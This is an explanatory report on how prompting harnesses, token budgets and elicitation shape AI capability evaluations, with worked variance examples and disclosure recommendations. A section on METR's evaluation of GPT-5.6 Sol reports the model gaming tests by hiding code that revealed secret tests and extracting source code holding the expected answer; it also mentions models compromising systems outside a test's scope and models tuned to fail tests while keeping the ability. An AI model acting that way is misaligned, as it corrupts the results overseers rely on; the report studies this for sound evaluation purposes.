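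Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but rarely do so. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice for AI developers, lists capabilities and propensities separately. The capabilities include hacking and long-term planning, and the propensities include inventing information and performing unreliably. On that view, a model that solves a puzzle in one attempt out of ten has the capability to solve it but also a propensity to fail.

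Harnesses also affect models' propensities. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports a preliminary finding by OpenAI that a production harness and system prompt could cut the measured propensity of OpenAI's models to compromise systems outside a test's scope by a factor of more than 100.

### Three questions for a test

| Question | Suitable test | Puzzle example |
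|---|---|---|
| What does the model do under fixed conditions? | The same simple harness and budget for every model | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| What does it do as users get it? | The memory, tools and limits of the real product | The Provider Adapter harness comes close |
| What is the most that anyone could get from it with a stated effort? | A search for good prompts and harnesses, up to that effort | Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per ARC puzzle |

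Testing models under fixed conditions is the natural way to compare them, but their scores still depend partly on the prompt, which may suit one model better than another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members that includes the US, the UK and the EU, says evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to learn, because a badly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do with a better one.

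A test of a model as users receive it has to match a particular use. OpenAI's rerun of ARC-AGI-3 with its products' memory settings comes closer to what a customer would see, but it doesn't show what an expert could get out of GPT-5.6 Sol with a month of work and a large budget.

The highest score anyone could get is the hardest of the three to find, because scores often keep rising with effort. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reviews several ways to measure this maximum. An evaluator can report the score at a fixed level of spending, the score at which further spending stops helping much, or the cost of reaching a chosen score. METR counts taking the best of several attempts as a choice of harness, so the total cost should include the discarded attempts.

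The token budget can greatly affect a model's score. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before the best models' success rate drops below 80%. The limit was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. If a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

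### Elicitation and how to measure its gains

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance on a task. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques that the puzzle studies also use: prompts that encourage planning, several candidate answers, loops that refine an answer, and copies of a model that criticise one another. Evaluators also give models tools, such as a command line, and sometimes fine-tune the models (train them a little further).

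An evaluator who keeps adjusting a harness until the score rises may only be fitting it to the test questions. The International Network calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. This works well for large sets, but a set of 100 Connections puzzles would leave only about 25 for the final score, where a result of 80% has a standard error of 8 points.

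METR (2024), in an older set of guidelines that it called informed guesses, sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. An example is a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult concept, or need a hint that applies to only one task.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more errors.

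Evaluators should correct spurious failures even in the final test. They should try to fix real failures on practice tasks, and count any that remain against the model. The loss of reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 looks like a spurious failure, because keeping that reasoning should help in almost any long task. GPT-4o's failure to find the words that follow CLUB looks real.

The simplest measure of an elicitation gain is the difference between two scores, but the same difference can remove very different shares of the failures. A rise from 50% to 60% removes 20% of the failures, while a rise from 89% to 99% removes about 91%. Where reliability matters, METR suggests converting a success rate p to −log₁₀(1 − p), which rises by 1 each time the failure rate falls tenfold. On this scale, the first rise is an increase of 0.10 and the second is an increase of 1.04.

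Another approach compares elicitation with a bigger training run. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Let S(C) be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computation C, and S₊(C) its score with some improvement added after training. The compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which

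S(gC) = S₊(C)

Suppose a model scores 40% by itself and 55% in a loop. If a model trained with eight times as much computation also scores 55% without the loop, the loop's gain is 8 in terms of training computation. UK AISI describes the improvements researchers have found as comparable to five to twenty times more training computation.

That range is useful as history, but it is hard to update because calculating g requires a series of plain models that differ mainly in training compute, which companies seldom publish. The gain also leaves out the cost of running the loop, and it is undefined if no plain model reaches the improved score. It suits small improvements to older models better than a harness that raises a score on ARC puzzles from 5% to 50%.

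### Why a low score can't rule out a capability

Evaluators put effort into elicitation largely because of an argument about safety:

1. A decision about safety depends on what a model could do in capable hands.
2. Multi-call harnesses can raise a model's performance without retraining it.
3. A low single-call score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a capability.

The claim about capable hands is most convincing for deliberate misuse. METR points out that thieves could modify a stolen model, that anyone could modify an openly released one, and that the users of a popular product will try many approaches. A developer might also adjust a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps the underlying ability. If the worry is that a medical chatbot gives ordinary patients bad advice, its typical performance matters more than its best.

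Capability is also only part of the risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that public harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. An attacker might still need a laboratory, for example, or materials that governments control.

The claim about harnesses needs only some examples, and the experiments on Connections, the Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3 provide them. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, some multi-call designs did no better than a single call, or did worse. For harder and more practical tasks, the best evidence is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, who work mostly at UK AISI. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in one simple harness that summarised long histories, gave the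 models large token budgets and let them submit up to 999 answers per run.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget → tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M → 10M | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
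| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M → 30M | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The scoring also overstates the benefit of resubmission, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the model never identifies which one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who saw only the last answer would have got worse results than these figures suggest.

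The conclusion follows, but it is modest. A low single-call score leaves open whether the capability exists, and an evaluator still has to judge how likely it is. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model can do a dangerous task in a good harness. If the model can do it, assume that a single-call test would still miss this 60% of the time. If the model can't, the test always comes out negative. After a negative result, the probability that the model can do the task is

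(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

A better test that misses a real capability only 10% of the time would bring the probability down to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why elicitation is worth the effort. If a test is certain to miss the capability, a negative result provides no evidence. UK AISI has a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so failures at 5 million tokens would have been very weak evidence that the models couldn't do it.

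### Objections

Deciding to release a model doesn't require proof that it lacks a capability, which no test can give if a better harness might always exist. Real attackers have limited budgets too. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop looking for improvements once they have fixed the spurious failures and at least the five most important causes of failure on the practice tasks. They then run the final test and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong. UK AISI is working on a similar rule for budgets, based on whether a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows.

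This answers the objection only for today's harnesses. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a test puts an upper limit on risk only if the evaluator's stand-in for an attacker is at least as dangerous as the real one. Much better harnesses could break that condition after a model is public, and a developer can't take back an open-weight model. METR (2024) therefore recommended a safety margin for later improvements, and tried to estimate its size with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A finding that a capability is absent should include the date of the test and how much effort went into eliciting the capability.

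ARC Prize raises a different objection, that harness scores give models credit for human work. This matters less for safety than for a leaderboard, because an attacker can also use human work, including any good harness that someone has published. A score's relevance to safety depends on whether the attacker could supply the same help. An attacker could easily tell a model to check every answer, but couldn't supply a hint that only an expert could write if the danger is that the model will replace the expert. METR's rule that needing task-specific hints is a real failure fits this reasoning well.

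When researchers compare models, it matters what caused a gain in score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, want evaluators to work out whether a gain comes from the model, the harness or the interaction between them. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show why the interaction can't be ignored. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter, a difference of 37.3 points. If the model changes first, the newer model adds 7.6 points and the better harness adds 29.7. If the harness changes first, it adds 37.2 points and the newer model adds 0.1. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain came from the model.

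The most serious objection is that harness gains may be disappearing as developers train models to do the steps themselves. Reasoning models already write the chains of thought that Doyle had to request from GPT-4o. In Doyle's results, the gain was smaller for o1-preview than for GPT-4o in percentage points, but not relative to the room for improvement. The most elaborate design raised the share of perfect games over the plain loop by 38 points for GPT-4o and 11 points for o1-preview, which had only 24 points left to gain. As a share of the games that weren't perfect under the plain loop, the improvement was 43% for GPT-4o and 46% for o1-preview.

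McFadyen and colleagues found better evidence of a decline. They compared one long run with ten short runs with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the ten short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did better with one long run. But these trends are based on only six models, and even the strongest would arise by chance about one time in 18.

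In the same experiments, newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large, including on harder tasks. The benefit of many short attempts seems to be fading. A long attempt still needs a harness that keeps track of the work, and this can matter a lot even to a strong model: GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from better memory. Zhang and colleagues argue that no upgrade to the model will remove this dependence, since a model receives only what the harness sends it. This is clearly true of information that the harness has deleted.

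Zhang and colleagues' broader claim, that the harness often matters more than the model, is weaker. One of their main examples is SWE-Bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness. But they limit the claim to models of similar ability, whose scores will naturally differ little. In Doyle's tests, where the two models were further apart, the choice of model mattered more.

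If a model scores nearly as well with one call as with several on some kind of task, a single-call test is good enough for that kind of task. An evaluator can only find this out by running the more expensive multi-call test at least once.

### Current practice and official guidance

UK AISI now tests the strongest models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports which tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably. In its elicitation protocol, the institute requires a baseline and a pilot study and asks researchers to record failed ideas as well as successful ones. It also considers attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

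In its own measurements, METR sets token limits high enough for success rates to level off, according to a passage it quotes from its earlier work.

Developers differ widely in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarised reports on eight companies' models:

| Developer and model | Some of the elicitation reported |
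|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts at long virology questions, prompts revised after failures, a version without the usual refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges, several runs of software and machine-learning tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks, loops in which the model reflects on its work |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None mentioned |

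A company may do more than it reports, and newer models have since replaced all eight. Still, in 2025 the first three companies were already using repeated attempts and multi-call harnesses to look for dangerous capabilities, and a single-call score would have been a poor substitute for these methods.

The EU's code covers two of the three questions directly. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their risk evaluations. At a minimum, their effort has to match what relevant misusers could manage, and the test conditions have to match the model's expected use, including similar harnesses and tools. The code also says evaluation teams should get enough computing power for long and parallel runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time (for example, at least 20 business days).

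The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act itself is binding, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

All US guidance is voluntary. NIST released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment until the end of March. The draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation", according to the International Network, whose July guidance builds on the draft. The network's guidance mostly leaves agents, the systems that depend most on a multi-call harness, to other documents.

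NIST's draft on misuse also explains why the EU's standard will be hard to meet. Evaluators may not have an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and rehearsing some attacks realistically would be dangerous or unethical. A company can claim to have matched likely misusers, but outsiders will find that hard to check.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks shows how much a capability estimate can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

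OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of the model and to its private reasoning, as well as a guide for outside evaluators on setting up the Codex harness. METR compares the model's behaviour with that of other models in METR's own simple agent harness, and reports no separate time horizon for Codex.

Cheating was a bigger problem than the harness. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in that harness. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

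| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Excluding the runs with cheating doesn't give a neutral figure, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

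Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of the work the model did properly, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as success combines skill at software engineering and skill at breaking tests in one score. Breaking tests is also a capability, and a worrying one, but the tasks weren't meant to measure it.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but the safety judgement therefore rested mostly on evidence other than the test score. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

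### From puzzles to other tasks

A large gain on a puzzle proves that a harness can sometimes get much more out of a model. Whether the same harness would help with another task depends on what caused the gain:

| Cause of the gain on a puzzle | What another task needs for the same benefit |
|---|---|
| Feedback on each guess | A reliable signal of success, such as a software test |
| Permitted mistakes | Failures that do little harm |
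| Smaller steps | A known way to divide the work |
| Many samples | A way to recognise the best answer |
| Better memory | A long task in which early discoveries matter later |
| Templates of past answers | Problems that follow the same patterns |

Software has many of these features, since a program can run the tests after each attempt and a failed attempt usually wastes only time. Medical advice has few of them, because nobody can try ten treatments on a patient and keep the best result. This fits UK AISI's finding that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

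A harness can also be too general to help much. Gertler and colleagues cite results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for them and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general-purpose one, so testing it only in AutoGPT would have underestimated the model by a factor of about three.

A low puzzle score doesn't reliably predict poor performance on other tasks either. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC Prize's official test despite its success in mathematics. NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence about performance on another, even when the two look closely related. Measuring how much a harness improves a model's hacking therefore requires testing the model on hacking tasks.

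## How to report single-call and multi-call results

In September 2026, many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had also published the comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Evaluators can make such mistakes less likely by using a design that separates the model's effect from the harness's, and by publishing a short list of facts with every score.

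### One harness for all, or every combination

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In the locked-harness design, the evaluator runs every model in the same harness. In the grid (factorial) design, the evaluator runs every model in every harness. The smallest valid grid has two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, model settings and scoring program in all four combinations.

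A locked harness gives a clear ranking for less money, but the ranking may hold only in that harness. Here is an invented example:

| | Plain harness | Harness with memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 54% | 80% | 67% |
| Average | 57% | 75% | 66% |

Model A leads by 6 points in the plain harness, and model B leads by 10 in the harness with memory. An evaluator who used only one harness could not detect the reversal.

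With a grid, the evaluator can split the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into three parts:

total variance = model + harness + interaction

The two models' averages each lie 1 point from the overall mean of 66%, so the model part is 1² = 1. The harness averages each lie 9 points from the mean, so the harness part is 9² = 81. If the two effects were additive, model A would score 65 + 57 − 66 = 56% in the plain harness. It scores 60%, which is 4 points higher. The other three scores also differ by 4 points from their additive values, so the interaction part is 4² = 16. The three parts sum to 98, the variance of the four scores.

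In a two-by-two grid, the models' ranking reverses between harnesses exactly when the interaction accounts for more of the variance than the model does. The harness accounts for 83% of the variance here, but this doesn't explain the reversal, because a harness that raised both models' scores equally would leave their order unchanged.

If the evaluator runs each combination only once, the estimated interaction also includes chance variation. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, therefore adds a fourth part for variation between repeated runs.

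### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran a grid of their own, with GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses. The tasks were 100 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software, and the model had up to 50 steps for each. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the prompt, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools, explained errors more clearly and retried. The full harness also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. These are the averages of two runs per combination:

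| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching from the minimal harness to the full one raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while models using the same harness differed by at most 5 points. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance in scores, the model for 3%, and the interaction between the two for 9%.

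The grid supports the researchers' thesis that, on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similar models. The exact proportions depend on which models and harnesses they chose. They picked three models within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard and compared a deliberately bare harness with a very elaborate one. They don't claim that the proportions would hold elsewhere.

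The reversals in the grid are weaker evidence. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the order of the models reversed in six. Six is the maximum, because the order of two models can't differ between every pair of three harnesses. But if the three models were equally good and chance alone ranked them in each harness, six reversals would still appear 47% of the time. Three of the six also depend on a lead of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts.

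The two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point, which suggests that the reversals are not just noise. The runs agree surprisingly closely, though. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found standard deviations above 1.5 points between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. If those runs covered all 500 tasks, that corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 3 points on a set of 100.

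Other tests suggest that a harness's effect depends on the model. On one set of software tasks in *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored higher than a MiniMax model in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool but lower in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models on scientific work in both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and neither harness was consistently better.

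Limiting the thesis to long tasks makes sense, because a harness has many more chances to lose information or catch an error over 50 steps than over four guesses. The thesis therefore doesn't cover Connections, but Doyle's results for two models, each run with his plain loop and his most elaborate design for that model, form a rough two-by-two grid. The model accounts for about 77% of the variance in the share of puzzles solved perfectly, the harness for 18% and the interaction between them for 5%.

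### How far harnesses agree

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the same problem with existing results. Their main data were 29,923 attempts on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs many models in more than one harness. They calculated how closely two harnesses agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a very large number of tasks, their measure reduces to

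agreement = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction)

where V_model is the variance from differences between models that persist across harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the agreement is 0.5.

Agreement was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95), and lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, at 0.151 (95% interval nearly zero to 0.58). The estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses. These two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of harness probably affects rankings more on some benchmarks than on others, but the true value for Online-Mind2Web could be far from 0.151.

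Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking based on h harnesses can't exceed

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / h)

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Similarly, running a thousand more Connections puzzles in one loop would give a very precise score for that loop but would not show whether another loop would rank the models differently.

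Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of the models alone (0.148 to 0.841). A customer can therefore use such a leaderboard to choose between systems, but a researcher may learn little from it about which model is better.

### The same test twice

A model's score can change between runs even when the set-up stays the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which the model handles customer service for a shop. Both runs used the same harness, with the randomness setting at zero. The model completed 11 tasks in the first run (0.733) and 13 in the second (0.867).

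They also compared four harnesses, running each combination of model and harness once. The largest change was for GPT-4o, which scored 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another. That is a difference of four tasks, only twice the difference between the identical runs. The researchers sensibly treat these results as rough estimates. But the same harness came last for all three models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

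Scores on larger tests vary too. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, two equally good systems run once each would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. Averaging five runs of each system lowers that threshold to just under 2 points.

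They recommend calculating in advance how much data a comparison needs. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in perfect Connections games from 72% to 76%. If each arm used its own puzzles, the evaluator would need about 1,900 per arm, which is more than the *Times* has published. Giving both arms the same puzzles and repeating each one would reduce the number of puzzles needed.

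Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests office work in business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p, its chance of solving it in all of k runs is pᵏ, so a 90% success rate gives only a 73% chance of three successes in a row. Reports should give the chance of success in all k runs alongside pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if any run succeeds.

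### What a report should state

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting |
| Full text of the prompts | Small details, such as the order of the words, can give away the answer |
| Model calls and tokens per puzzle | A gain may come from extra samples and not from the design |
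| Cost, with the date | Cost shows whether a method is practical, and prices change |
| Source of the feedback | Unsolved problems have no answer key |
| Permitted mistakes | In the plain loop, o1-preview finished every Connections puzzle but played only 76% perfectly |
| What passes between calls | A model may have to repeat any work that the harness deletes |
| Tools, and decisions made by code | Code may do part of the task |
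| Puzzle-specific hints | The hints may not help with other puzzles |
| Number of runs and of failed requests | One run may be lucky, and a server error isn't a wrong answer |
| Hidden or public puzzles | Developers can study public puzzles, and models may train on them |

The code's contribution to a score is easy to overlook. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which a model has to download and clean trade records from an unreliable source. In the original version, the harness controlled retries, duplicate removal and the timing of submission. Two leading models each scored 97.5 on the published leaderboard, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

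The researchers then gave those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. On one task, all seven models had submitted identical, correct records in the original harness. After the change, with five trials per model, four models scored a perfect 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and two scored zero. Doyle's loop makes one such decision when it submits the last group automatically, so a report on it should mention that rule.

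Several published proposals cover parts of this list. The Harness Card from Zhang and colleagues has seven headings, including tools, context, retries and checks on the output. Gertler and colleagues propose a record that adds the model version and any standing instructions. It also has separate entries for the harness at the start of a run, the changes made during it and the harness at the end. A harness that rewrites itself as it plays needs those entries, because a description written at publication would miss the changes.

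Both teams wrote mainly with software agents in mind. Neither proposal has a separate field for answer-key feedback, permitted wrong guesses or whether the tasks were public. But Gertler and colleagues allow extra fields for particular subjects, so these three could become a standard addition to their record for puzzles.

ARC Prize's testing policy meets many of the items on the list. The organisation publishes its test code and the settings for each model, including reasoning effort and token limits. It declares any tools, calculates costs at retail prices and posts replays of every ARC-AGI-3 game. It labels the two harnesses separately, and if it leaves out a reasoning level, it explains why. Outside teams that want a verified score must publish their full code, and on ARC-AGI-3 their scores on public and semi-private games must be within 15 points of each other. The main weakness is that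 ARC Prize runs each test only once, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary between runs.

### Adding one change at a time

Good disclosure tells readers what a harness contained, but not which part of it raised the score. To find that out, an evaluator can test the same model on the same puzzles under five conditions:

1. **Single call.** The model gets a plain prompt with the rules and returns the whole answer.
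2. **Repeated samples.** The program sends the same prompt many times, up to the budget of the full architecture, and submits the most common answer.
3. **Steps without feedback.** The model solves the puzzle in several calls. The program passes on its earlier answers but never reveals whether they are right.
4. **Steps with feedback.** The program now reports whether each step is right, or whether it breaks a rule.
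5. **Full architecture.** The program adds everything else, such as special prompts, hints and extra checks.

Condition 1 needs no extra model calls, because its score is the average score of the individual samples in condition 2. Conditions 2 to 5 should have the same token budget. If solving the puzzle in steps uses fewer tokens than the budget allows, the program can use the rest for more attempts and a vote.

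In the third condition for Connections, the program would remove the four guessed words after each guess, whether or not they belonged together, and check all four groups only at the end. The evaluator should score the fourth condition twice, once by the share of perfect games and once by the share of puzzles finished within three mistakes. The first score is the fair comparison with the third condition, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the permitted mistakes add.

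The size of each gain can depend on the order in which parts are added. For example, feedback may help a model less once it has good hints. Removing one part at a time from the full architecture is therefore also worthwhile. If adding and removing a part give different estimates of its effect, the report should include both.

Some puzzles don't allow all five conditions. For the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3, the comparison has to start at condition 4, with as little memory as possible.

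### The o1-preview study as an example

Here is Doyle's o1-preview experiment on 100 Connections puzzles, arranged in this order:

| Condition | Arm | Answer-key feedback | Wrong guesses permitted | Puzzle knowledge supplied | Solved | Solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Oneshot-o1 | None | 0 | Rules | 79% | 72% |
| Repeated samples | **Not run** | None | 0 | Rules | **?** | **?** |
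| Steps without feedback | **Not run** | None | 0 | Rules | **?** | **?** |
| Steps with feedback | Vanilla-o1 | After each guess | 3 | Rules | 100% | 76% |
| Full architecture | Actor-o1 | After each guess | 3 | Rules and patterns of past answers | 99% | 87% |

Without the two missing rows, nobody can fully determine how much extra calls, smaller steps, feedback and permitted mistakes each contributed to the plain loop's 21-point gain.

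The 11-point rise in perfect games from Vanilla-o1 to Actor-o1 has the same problem, because Actor-o1 added several things at once. To find out which of them mattered, an evaluator would have to split the last row into several.

Both missing rows would be easy to run. For the first, a program would collect complete solutions from separate calls and submit the most common one. The program should draw as many samples as Actor-o1's budget allows, because a vote among three or five solutions wouldn't be a fair test. Doyle ran each arm only once per puzzle because of the cost, but the missing rows should get several runs if the aim is to explain a gain of a few points. Testing a current model would also require harder puzzles.

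### Cost, secrecy and favouritism

A grid multiplies the cost of a test, but the total varies widely. Zhang and colleagues report spending $215.79 on their nine combinations. GPT-5.4 cost $34.19 in the minimal harness and $23.05 in the full one, so the more elaborate harness wasn't always more expensive. The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published, with six effort settings in each of two harnesses, cost about $358,500 in total. The two runs at maximum effort cost about $43,400 and would have been enough by themselves to show that the harness mattered.

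Using fewer tasks can cut much of the cost. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full nine-benchmark set at more than $47,000. They project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71. This works because several different benchmarks give more information about a model's general ability than many similar tasks do. An evaluator who cares only about Connections can't save money this way, but could run the grid on a random sample of puzzles and use the full set for the main result. Even an evaluator with a small budget can include the list of facts, since nearly all of them are already at hand.

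Companies have a better reason to withhold details of a commercial harness, because a competitor could copy them. Gertler and colleagues reply that public disclosure needn't include source code or private prompts. A company could publish a structured description and digital fingerprints of the private files, and an authorised auditor could later check that the files match. They point to the software industry, where partial lists of a product's components have made supply chains easier to audit. They expect leaderboards and large customers to push companies to disclose by refusing systems without a description.

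This seems workable for puzzles, since a company can state that its prompt contains 24 patterns of past answers without printing them. Readers would still have to trust the company until an auditor checked the claim. If a company won't disclose even that, its score can measure the whole product, but nobody should use it to rank models.

The third objection is that a locked harness may suit one developer's models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark that companies' models do best in the companies' own software. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Even a neutral party writing a harness has to make choices about memory and tools that will fit some models better than others.

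A grid of outside harnesses can reveal this bias, and reporting each model's score in its developer's harness as well lets every company show its best result. But the Provider Adapter is different software for each company, so these scores don't come from a locked harness and don't form a true grid with the Standard scores. The gap between a model's two scores shows how much the model depends on its developer's memory features, which is useful to anyone who plans to run it in different software.
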